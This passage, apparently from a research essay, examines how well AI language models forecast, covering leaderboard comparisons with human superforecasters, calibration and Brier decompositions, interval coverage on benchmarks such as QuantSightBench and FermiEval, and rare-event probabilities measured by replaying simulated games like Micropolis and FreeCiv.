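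The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Newer AI systems have answered different questions, so comparing raw Brier scores would favor whichever group had the easier ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty.

For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, shows how this works for the 39 superforecasters. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score. Cassi's system beat the market by slightly more on later questions, with an adjusted score of −0.0220.

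Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores at once. It fits a model of the form

Brier score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + bⱼ + noise,

where aᵢ is lower for better forecasters and bⱼ is higher for harder questions. Two forecasters with no questions in common can still be compared through others who overlap with both. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that their comparison depended entirely on intermediate models. Every link in such a chain adds error, and the chain gets longer each year.

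Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI models with a two-year-old snapshot of superforecasters' performance. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the baseline is fair. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster points out that new AI entries arrive every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

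The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges much of this. It cautions that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### How much of the score comes from the market price?

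ForecastBench's main leaderboard also makes it hard to tell how well a model forecasts by itself, because the prompt for market questions includes the market's price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated how much models' forecasts improve when they are given the market price. ForecastBench now publishes scores on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. On market questions, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%. With the price they typically scored 68.1, which is less than the 70.9 they would have earned by submitting it unchanged.

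Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did reliably worse than the market, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison used the market price on the due date, which is newer than the price in the prompt, so matching it was slightly harder than copying the prompt's price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market when tested individually. Dominus defends testing these two individually because other people had already singled them out. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was leading the same leaderboard, so the individual test makes its result look stronger than it is.

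A firm that asks about its own contract or software update has no market price to give the model. A system's high score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it will answer the firm's question, unless it also does well without the market price.

### FutureEval

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters for each of its FutureEval tournaments. The professionals and the AI entrants, called bots, answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

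100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −1.25 per question against the professionals over 99 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither gap is distinguishable from chance. If the professionals gave 50% to whatever happened, a score of −1.25 would be equivalent to the bots giving it 49.4%, and −0.26 to their giving it 49.9%. The score of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 would be equivalent to 40.9%.

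These averages also include questions whose answers are numbers or one of several options. On the 63 yes-or-no questions in the spring, the bots were 2.51 points behind, which is still a small gap on a small sample. Individual professionals kept more of a lead than the team scores suggest. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

FutureEval and ForecastBench both put the best AI systems close to expert level. Because they have different weaknesses, their agreement is more persuasive than either leaderboard alone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, after arguing a year earlier that they could not compete. However, he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

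### A forecasting system and a single answer

The leading entrants are systems built around language models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves news and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. Many of the best FutureEval bots also combine several searches and models.

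Metaculus enters simpler bots for comparison. Each searches for news, gives one model a standard prompt of about 30 lines, repeats the forecast five times and combines the answers. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Some of that fall is due to the choice of model, because the simple bot used GPT-5.1 while most of the leading bot makers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4. Adding more bots to a team indiscriminately doesn't help either. In the summer, the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

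Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, which would put them level with top humans by the end of 2026. He gives no data for this estimate. He also presumably assumes that the general model can search the web, but an agent that asks a model for a probability in the middle of a task may not let it search.

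In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them search, news or market prices. They compared the models with the opening section's flat forecaster, which here gives every question the same probability, the overall share of questions that resolved yes. On the roughly 1,500 later questions, the flat forecaster had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 and early 2026 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a modest improvement. The larger of two older Qwen models was indistinguishable from the flat forecaster, and the smaller one was worse.

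Even those scores may overstate the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues counted questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to the models, but three of the four Claude models have training data that runs past that date, and that data could include some of the answers. Newer versions were no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

When a model forecasts from memory alone, remembering similar past events wrongly may hurt its accuracy more than not remembering them. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested how well four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, recalled the results of past prediction markets and forecast new ones. It matched each new question with the ten most similar old ones. Forecasts were worst where the model had recalled the wrong result for those similar questions. Having no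 memory of them was associated with about a third as much extra error. This is a correlation, and a lack of training data on some subjects could cause both the false memories and the poor forecasts. For markets that were still open, the paper also had to measure error as distance from the market price, which penalises a model for disagreeing with traders even when the model is right.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

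A Brier score of 0.19 doesn't show whether a model's main weakness is calibration or discrimination. The decomposition from the opening section, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, separates the two. To compute it, sort N forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts with probability pₖ, and the event happens in a share oₖ of them. Write o for the share across all N. Then

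Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The terms are miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty in the events. The identity is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same, and approximate when researchers group forecasts into bins such as 0–10%.

Li and colleagues report the decomposition for a Claude Opus model on the later questions:

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

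Removing all the miscalibration would improve the score only to 0.181. The larger problem is weak discrimination, since the forecasts account for only 16% of the uncertainty (0.034 out of 0.215). On older questions, some of whose answers the model had probably read, discrimination was higher (0.048), but so was miscalibration (0.023).

The 0.012 is an average of squared gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. Its square root is 0.11, so the typical gap was about 11 percentage points. A decision that depends on whether a risk is 5% or 15% could easily go wrong with errors of that size, even though they barely affect the Brier score.

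### Prophet Arena

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also measured accuracy and calibration separately. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, collects questions from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news reports and current prices. It covered 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. For calibration, they used the expected calibration error, or ECE:

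ECE = (1/N) Σ nₖ |pₖ − oₖ|.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so an ECE of 0.04 means an average gap of 4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues equate it with Murphy's miscalibration term, but that term is the average of the squared gaps, so the two figures are not interchangeable. The alarmist in the opening section, who gave 80% where the failure rate was 40%, has a miscalibration term of 0.0925 and an ECE of 0.30.

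| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

Lower is better in both columns, and the rankings differ between them. Llama-4-Scout was better calibrated than the market but much less accurate, because it was worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market and better calibrated. However, all five models were given the market's price, so they started from a good forecast.

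Several models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was still far off, but less accurate in the final hours, as traders reacted to news. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts from the last three hours from the main results.

An average such as ECE can hide where the errors are. A reliability diagram shows them by plotting observed frequency against stated probability for each bin. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Yang and colleagues drew one diagram for the best calibrated of 23 models, OpenAI's o3, and one for the worst. The two models were similarly calibrated in the middle of the range. They differed in the lowest bin (0–10%) and the highest (90–100%), where o3 was almost always right. Because many forecasts fall in those bins, this difference also helps explain why o3 was more accurate.

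Being almost always right in the lowest bin is good evidence that o3 rarely dismisses something that then happens. It is weaker evidence about the exact probabilities. If a model gives 8% to each of 500 events and none of them happens, every forecast points the right way and every one is too high. The bin also mixes forecasts of 0.5% with forecasts of 9%, so it can't show whether a model would recognise the 1-in-200 penalty clause. (Tests in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities, are better suited to that.)

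Nel (2025) also tested frontier models on 300 Kalshi questions, with much less favourable results. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models were systematically overconfident and mostly scored worse than the flat forecaster. The news and prices that Prophet Arena supplies may account for some of the difference. Seeing a market price could lead a model to answer 60% where it might otherwise have answered 85%. If so, Prophet Arena's low calibration errors apply to models with good evidence in their prompts, and a user who supplies only a question should expect results closer to Nel's.

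### Post-training and the form of the question

Overconfidence also depends on how developers trained the model and how the user asks. A base model has only learned to predict the next word. Developers then make it useful in conversation by training it to follow instructions, which is part of post-training.

*Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the two kinds of model using folktexts, a toolbox that turns survey data into prediction tasks about people. A question might give someone's age, schooling and occupation and ask whether the person earns more than a certain amount. People with the same description have different incomes, so even a perfect forecaster would often have to answer with a probability such as 70%.

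The researchers tested 17 models on five such tasks. They first posed the question as multiple choice and read off the probability that the model assigned to each answer as its next word. These probabilities were good at separating people with different outcomes but were badly calibrated. Base models overstated the uncertainty, with probabilities too close to the middle, while instruction-tuned models understated it, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1 regardless of how uncertain the outcomes were.

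Asking the instruction-tuned models to state a probability in words instead, as one would in a chat, improved calibration substantially. So the models still had information about how uncertain the outcomes were after instruction tuning, but the probability of the answer "yes" no longer reflected it well.

A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that 70% of people with a certain description earn more than the threshold, and that post-training rewards the model with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "yes" with probability r, its expected reward is

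0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which is highest when r = 1. The reward pushes the model towards certainty about which answer to give, although the person's income remains uncertain. At 55% or 95%, the best r would still be 1. A written "70%" escapes this pressure, because a model can be nearly certain that "70%" is the right thing to write.

Real post-training is more varied than this, and the calculation doesn't explain why base models err in the opposite direction. Base models are trained with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that rewards calibrated predictions of the next word in ordinary text. That calibration may not carry over to an artificial multiple-choice question about a stranger's income, which is unlike most of that text. A base model may spread its probability across the answer letters for reasons unrelated to income.

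The experiment favours asking a chat model for a numerical probability over reading its confidence from its choice of answer. An agent that picks "safe" over "unsafe" with 99% internal probability hasn't necessarily estimated the risk at 1%. Asking in words improves on a poor starting point but doesn't guarantee good calibration. Li and colleagues' models all stated their probabilities as numbers, and the Opus model was still typically off by 11 points.

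The form of the question may also matter less for later models. When Yang and colleagues varied the prompt and the method of extracting probabilities, calibration stayed stable for most of the 2025 models they tested. Better training could explain this, but so could the news and prices in the prompt, which give every version of the question the same starting point. Testing current models with and without that evidence would distinguish between these explanations.

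## How often does the true figure fall inside the range a model gives?

When the outcome is a quantity, a user can ask for a range instead of a single probability. On one large test from 2026, the best model's 90% intervals contained the true figure about 80% of the time. On an earlier test, small models' 99% intervals contained it only about two thirds of the time. The reason for the shortfall is less clear. Some ranges are too narrow around a good estimate, and others are centered on a bad one.

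### Asking for a range and scoring it

The prompt in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) is typical. It gives the model a question, some background and the rule for settling the answer, then asks for a 90% prediction interval, given as a lower end, a median and an upper end.

When Qin and Andriushchenko left the confidence level out of the prompt, the share of ranges containing the true figure fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a user who asks only for "a range" tends to get a narrower one, with no stated probability to check it against.

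Coverage alone would reward absurdly wide ranges. The Winkler interval score, which dates from 1972, therefore charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from L to U at level 1 − α, and a true figure y, it is

S = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest end, or 0 if y is inside).

A lower score is better. At the 90% level α is 0.10, so each dollar of width adds 1 point to the score and each dollar by which the range misses the true figure adds 20.

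Suppose a repair bill is equally likely to be anything from $100,000 to $200,000. The table gives the average score for four possible answers.

| Interval given | Coverage | Charge for width | Average charge for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| $105,000 to $195,000 | 90% | 90,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
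| $140,000 to $160,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 320,000 | 340,000 |

The very wide interval always contains the true figure but has the worst score. The interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile has the best score, because the Winkler score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α.

Forecasting questions can have answers in single digits or in billions, and the largest answers would dominate an average of raw scores. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the lower bound L, the upper bound U and the true figure y before scoring. A range from 100 to 200 then gets the same penalty for width as one from 1 million to 2 million.

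### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark, which appeared in April 2026, has 1,000 questions that a program generated from news articles. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. One asked for the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025, and let each one search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles before answering.

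No model reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is between 1 and 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain these shortfalls. The true figure fell outside the best model's ranges about twice as often as the 10% expected, and outside the worst model's almost four times as often.

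Coverage may be even lower on genuine forecasts. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recalling or looking up a fact, but two of the three examples they print can be answered that way. One asks how much yearly climate finance developed countries have promised by 2035, which governments had set at $300 billion in November 2024. The other asks how many people died in a June 2025 air crash, and the death toll was public by July.

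Coverage fell as the true answers got larger. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it in more than 80% of cases. When it was above 100,000, most models' ranges contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale. Mistakes with units could be part of the reason. If a question calls for a plain number and the model answers in millions, the range is off by a factor of a million. With natural logarithms, one such mistake adds about 276 points to the score, which averaged around 7 for the better models.

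Some of the drop may also come from grouping the questions by their true answers. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a company's sales a 5% chance of exceeding 100,000 and sets the upper end of the range there. The question enters the top group only if sales exceed 100,000, in which case the true figure is always outside the range. This probably accounts for a small part of the drop, since any forecaster would have predicted large figures for most of the questions with answers above 100,000. Grouping the questions by the model's median instead would remove the problem.

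More reasoning had a mixed effect on coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the effort setting for four models, supplying a paragraph of background instead of the search tool. From low to high effort, coverage rose from 65.4% to 72.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 69.9% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 63.1% to 65.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.1, it was 77.1% at low effort, 78.4% at medium and 76.0% at high. Only the change for Opus is clearly larger than chance would produce if the runs were independent.

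Searching didn't always help either. It helped the open-weight models most, and Qin and Andriushchenko infer that those models mainly lacked information. But with the search tool, GPT-5.1's ranges contained the true figure 74.6% of the time and Sonnet 4.5's 68.0%. Each model did better with the background paragraph, at every effort setting. Perhaps reading several articles made these two models more confident in their estimates than the articles justified.

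### Do models widen their ranges on harder questions?

A useful range is wider when the model's estimate is likely to be further from the true answer. To test this, Qin and Andriushchenko compared the width of each range with the error of its midpoint, after dividing both by the true answer. For all the models, wider ranges tended to go with larger errors.

However, dividing both the width of the range and the error by the true value produces some of that relationship automatically. Suppose a model gives an estimate of 100 and a range from 90 to 110. If the true value is 100, the relative width is 0.2 and the relative error is zero. If the true value is 10, the relative width is 2 and the relative error is 9. Relative width and relative error rise together even though the model gave the same range in both cases.

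Other evidence suggests that models widen their ranges too little, if at all, on harder questions. Across all 11 models, coverage was about 86% on questions where the model took one round of searching and reasoning, and 65% where it took five. The models probably took more rounds on harder questions. If they had widened their ranges enough, coverage would have stayed the same.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for full probability distributions over real-world quantities and found even less adjustment. The distributions were about as informative as five observations from the underlying data, but a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

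Models also widen their ranges too little when asked for a higher confidence level. Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The ranges got wider, but coverage fell further short of the target at each higher level.

### Results from later models

No coverage figures on QuantSightBench seem to have appeared for the leading models of late 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch tested some of them on 371 numeric questions between June and August 2026, using a score for whole distributions that is closely related to the CRPS. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.128, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.130 at a low effort setting, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.135. The 95% intervals for these scores overlap heavily. A model can improve its score through better central estimates as well as better-calibrated ranges, so the results don't show whether the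 newer models are less overconfident.

Direct evidence comes from a different task, estimating effects from simulated data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models invented scenarios, such as farmers whose decision to irrigate affects soil erosion. The models could write and run code to estimate the size of an effect, and had to give a 95% interval with each estimate. Leban and colleagues knew the true effects because they had generated the data. On both exams, the intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and Leban and colleagues judged intervals to be the weakest area for every model, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On the harder exam, GPT-6 Astra made the best yes-or-no decisions of any model but finished fourth overall because of its intervals.

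*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to the model that came last on QuantSightBench, on forecasting the results of planned machine-learning experiments. In 144 cases from 24 data sets, the model's 80% intervals contained 51.4% of the results.

### FermiEval

At very high confidence levels, the shortfall is larger. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark built from Science Olympiad questions that ask for rough estimates, such as the total weight in pounds of all the ants on Earth. Each answer is a power of ten, and the models give a range as two whole-number exponents, so 10 and 12 mean 10 billion to 1 trillion.

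Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model 500 questions, requesting intervals at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage hardly changed as the requested level rose. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Restricting the models to whole powers of ten should have made high coverage easier. A forecaster that must round its range to whole steps while keeping at least 90% of its probability inside will usually include more than 90%. But the restriction also prevents a model from widening its range slightly, which may explain part of the flatness.

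Errors in the answer key could also lower coverage at every confidence level. One of the four questions that Epstein and colleagues print is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres. A penny is 19 millimetres across, so about 2,750 fit in a square metre when laid in a grid, and covering the state would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵" would be right but would count as a miss. Even a well-calibrated model would score badly on questions with such errors, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

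### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but uses only part of it in each reply. They call this part a perception tunnel.

Write F(x) for the probability, according to the model's full beliefs, that the answer is x or less. The slice contains a share β of the total probability. It begins at a random position I, anywhere between 0 and 1 − β, and ends at I + β. The model mistakes the slice for the whole distribution. Asked for an interval at level 1 − α, it reports the points that cut off α/2 of the slice at each end. In terms of the full distribution, these points are at

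F(L) = I + β × α/2

F(U) = I + β × (1 − α/2).

Subtracting the first from the second gives the share of the full distribution that lies inside the range:

F(U) − F(L) = β(1 − α).

If the full beliefs are calibrated, this is also the coverage. The coverage doesn't depend on the slice's position, I, because I cancels out.

For example, let β be 0.65 and let the slice begin at the 10th percentile. A 90% interval then runs from the 13th to the 72nd percentile of the full distribution and contains 58.5% of it. Requesting a higher level widens the interval only within the slice, so coverage can't exceed 65%, which would explain why it levels off.

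| Level requested | Predicted coverage, β = 0.65 | GPT-4o-mini's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The prediction at 99% matches closely because 0.65 was chosen to fit the level at which coverage settles, so that match doesn't test the hypothesis. The other two rows are a weak test. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so coverage at 90% is about two standard errors above the prediction and coverage at 95% is about one below. The hypothesis predicts a rise of 6 points from the first row to the last, but observed coverage dipped and then ended 1 point higher. A constant 62% at every level fits the three figures slightly better than the formula does. The data are therefore compatible with a perception tunnel, but they don't support it over the simpler explanation that the requested level doesn't affect the model's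 ranges.

### Narrow ranges or misplaced ones?

Even a perfect match would not establish the hypothesis, because a quite different fault leads to the same formula. Suppose that a model gives honest, well-calibrated ranges on a share β of the questions. On the rest it makes a serious mistake, such as confusing square feet with square miles, and the whole range ends up far from the truth. It then covers a share 1 − α of the first group and none of the second, and its overall coverage is

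β × (1 − α) + (1 − β) × 0 = β(1 − α).

With β at 0.65, the prediction is again 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4%, so measuring coverage at different levels can't distinguish the hypothesis of a wrong centre from that of a narrow slice. The difference matters in practice because moderate widening fixes a narrow range but not one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Asking the same question many times might separate them. If the tunnel hypothesis is right, F(L) varies evenly from one reply to the next, between αβ/2 and αβ/2 + (1 − β). The point that cuts off the lowest α/2 of those values is

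αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2,

which is exactly where the lower end of an honest interval belongs. For a 90% interval, one would therefore take the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends, without needing to know β. Epstein and colleagues prove this but report no experiment that tries it. If a model makes the same conversion error every time, its ranges will cluster in the same wrong place and the procedure won't help. The test isn't perfect, because a model that makes a different error each time would also produce scattered ranges.

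The evidence from FermiEval is mixed. Epstein and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number and read off the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. Ranges built from those probabilities covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the answers at the three levels, so the model gave substantial weight to values that its written ranges left out, as the tunnel hypothesis predicts. The result is the reverse of that for yes-or-no questions about people's incomes, where written probabilities were better calibrated than internal ones. But the extra coverage came with a worse Winkler score at the 90% level, 33.3 against 27.9 for the written ranges.

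The size of the misses suggests misplaced ranges. GPT-4o-mini's average Winkler score at the 99% level was 237.6, and at that level each power of ten by which a range misses costs 200 points. Since 36% of the ranges missed, a typical miss must have been about three powers of ten outside the range, assuming that Epstein and colleagues scored the exponents directly, as their main formula implies. An error by a factor of a thousand looks more like a mistake in the calculation than a range trimmed at the edges, although a few extreme questions could be pulling the average up. (Epstein and colleagues also brought coverage close to the requested levels by widening the ranges according to past errors, a method called conformal prediction.)

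In CausalDS, by contrast, three quarters of the intervals that missed the true value had roughly the right centre but were too narrow. The models had a table of data and standard statistical methods to work with, which should keep the central estimate from going badly wrong, as it can when someone estimates a quantity such as the weight of the world's ants from memory.

Ning and colleagues' experiment shows that wider ranges don't always contain the true figure more often. When they added a written explanation of why the planned change should work, DeepSeek V4 Pro's ranges became 21% wider on average, but coverage fell slightly, to 49.3%. Widening every range around the same centre could not have reduced coverage. Either the centres moved, or the model widened ranges that already contained the answer and not the ones that missed it. Fewer than half of the explanations had the content the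 researchers were looking for, so this is only a rough test of a good explanation's effect.

The same model's coverage can also vary widely between subjects. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested one Claude model and two lightweight Gemini models on regression coefficients, which state how much an outcome changes with one measurement when the others stay fixed. The models' 90% intervals covered 80% to 90% of the ten coefficients in a diabetes data set, but only 10% to 40% of the ten in a breast cancer data set. The typical error on the breast cancer data was 2 to 4.6 times the standard deviation the model had stated. If the stated bell curve were right, half of all errors would be smaller than 0.67 times that standard deviation. Ten coefficients are too few to measure coverage precisely, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

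Coverage also counts a miss above the range the same as a miss below it. For a quantity that tends to grow, such as a cloud-computing bill, the upper end usually matters most, so its accuracy needs a separate check.

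## Do models give too much or too little probability to rare events?

A small probability can decide whether an action is worth taking, as with the 1-in-200 penalty clause. In a 2026 test that used simulated cities and games, all 24 models gave rare events too much probability on average. Part of that result comes from how the researchers chose the questions. In one of the games, the same models' low forecasts were too low. The answer therefore depends on whether one looks at rare events or at low forecasts.

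### Why the real world reveals so little

Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to each of 200 unrelated events. About four should happen if the model is right, and about two if the true chance is only 1%. But if the true chance is 2%, there is still nearly a one-in-four chance that two or fewer happen, so seeing two is weak evidence that the model's estimate was twice the true risk. A round of ForecastBench has only 500 questions, and most of them are not about rare events.

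Real events are also connected. One recession can cause hundreds of unlikely losses in the same month, and a decade without a recession can make every warning seem mistaken. Each event has only one chance to happen under its particular conditions, so nobody can observe its probability directly.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) proposed using simulated worlds instead, because researchers can run them forward immediately and produce as many unusual events as they need. Their first version settled each question with a single run, and they suggested running the same world many times as a next step.

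### Replaying a saved city

In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, took that step. For rare events they mainly used Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. The procedure was as follows:

1. They ran 15 of the game's built-in cities with no mayor and saved each one at game years 20 and 30.
2. For each of the 30 saved states, a program wrote a report on the city's condition, the history of six measures such as population and crime, and the disasters so far.
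3. Each model read the report and gave probabilities for 25 yes-or-no questions at each of four horizons, from 3 to 10 game years ahead.
4. The program restored the saved state 1,000 times, changed the seed of the random number generator each time, and ran the city forward.

Each of these runs is a replay, and the share of replays in which an event occurs serves as its true probability. A thousand replays of one saved city take less than two minutes. The questions included whether a nuclear meltdown would occur, whether two or more tornadoes would strike and whether a monster would appear twice.

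These probabilities have some sampling error. An event with a true chance of 1 in 200 should occur in about 5 of 1,000 replays, give or take 2. An event that never occurs in 1,000 replays could still have a chance of up to about 0.3%. Lee and colleagues counted an event as rare if it occurred in at least one replay but no more than 5% of them. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 were about such events.

### A score for small probabilities

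As with the penalty clause, the Brier score hardly punishes a small error about a rare event: when the true probability is q, a forecast of f adds only (f − q)² to the expected score. Lee and colleagues therefore scored the rare events in excess bits:

excess bits = q log₂(q / f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − f)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average extra penalty, under the logarithmic score, for forecasting f when the true probability is q, and it is zero when f equals q. A forecast of zero would make it infinite, so the scoring program raises any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%.

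The table shows both penalties for an event with a true probability of 1%.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0203 |
| 2% | 0.000100 | 0.0045 |
| 10% | 0.008100 | 0.1029 |

When an event's true probability is 1%, the Brier score barely separates a forecast of 0.1% from one of 2%, and it slightly favours 0.1%. In excess bits, the penalty for 0.1% is four and a half times the penalty for 2%. But a forecast of 10%, which is ten times too high, is penalised five times as much as 0.1%, which is ten times too low. A poor score on rare events therefore usually indicates overestimates.

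### The results for cities and civilisations

The 940 rare events in Micropolis had an average true probability of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%, so even the lowest was more than three times the true average.

More capable models overestimated less. The rank correlation between a model's average forecast and its position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was −0.68. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.048 excess bits. Claude Fable scored 0.084, the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.132, and Qwen3.5-Flash was last with 0.599. Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed, so these scores may understate what the models can do with more reasoning.

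They also ran the test in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. They saved eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, at turn 60 and replayed each one from that point 1,000 times, up to turn 210. The 300 rare events had an average true probability of 2%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. The link with capability was weaker here and could be due to chance.

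Always forecasting 5% would have beaten every model in both games. The comparison is harsh, because only someone who already knew that none of these events had a chance above 5% would choose that number.

### Choosing events because they are rare

The researchers selected the questions using knowledge of which events are rare, which a forecaster doesn't have. This selection makes any imprecise forecaster seem to give rare events too much probability.

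Suppose that half of a set of events have a 1% chance of happening and the other half have a 21% chance, and that a forecaster can't tell which are which. Its best estimate is 11% for every event. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, because 11% of the events happen. But anyone who can separate the two groups will find that it is eleven times the true probability for the 1% events and about half the true probability for the 21% events.

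The models also had less information than the simulator. Replays start from the complete saved game, while the models were given only a report about it. In FreeCiv, for example, the saved game records which technology each civilisation is researching, but the report does not. If the Latvians are researching bronze, their chance of discovering the university by turn 90 might be 1%, while someone with only the report might reasonably estimate 15%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured error may come from this missing information rather than from poor forecasting.

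An unbiased forecaster with little information would have made most of the models' overestimate on rare FreeCiv events. As a forecast for each question, the researchers took the average true probability of the same question in the other seven games. That average uses no details of the game in question and has no tendency to exaggerate disasters. On the 300 rare events, these forecasts averaged 17% and the models' averaged 21%, while the true average was 2%.

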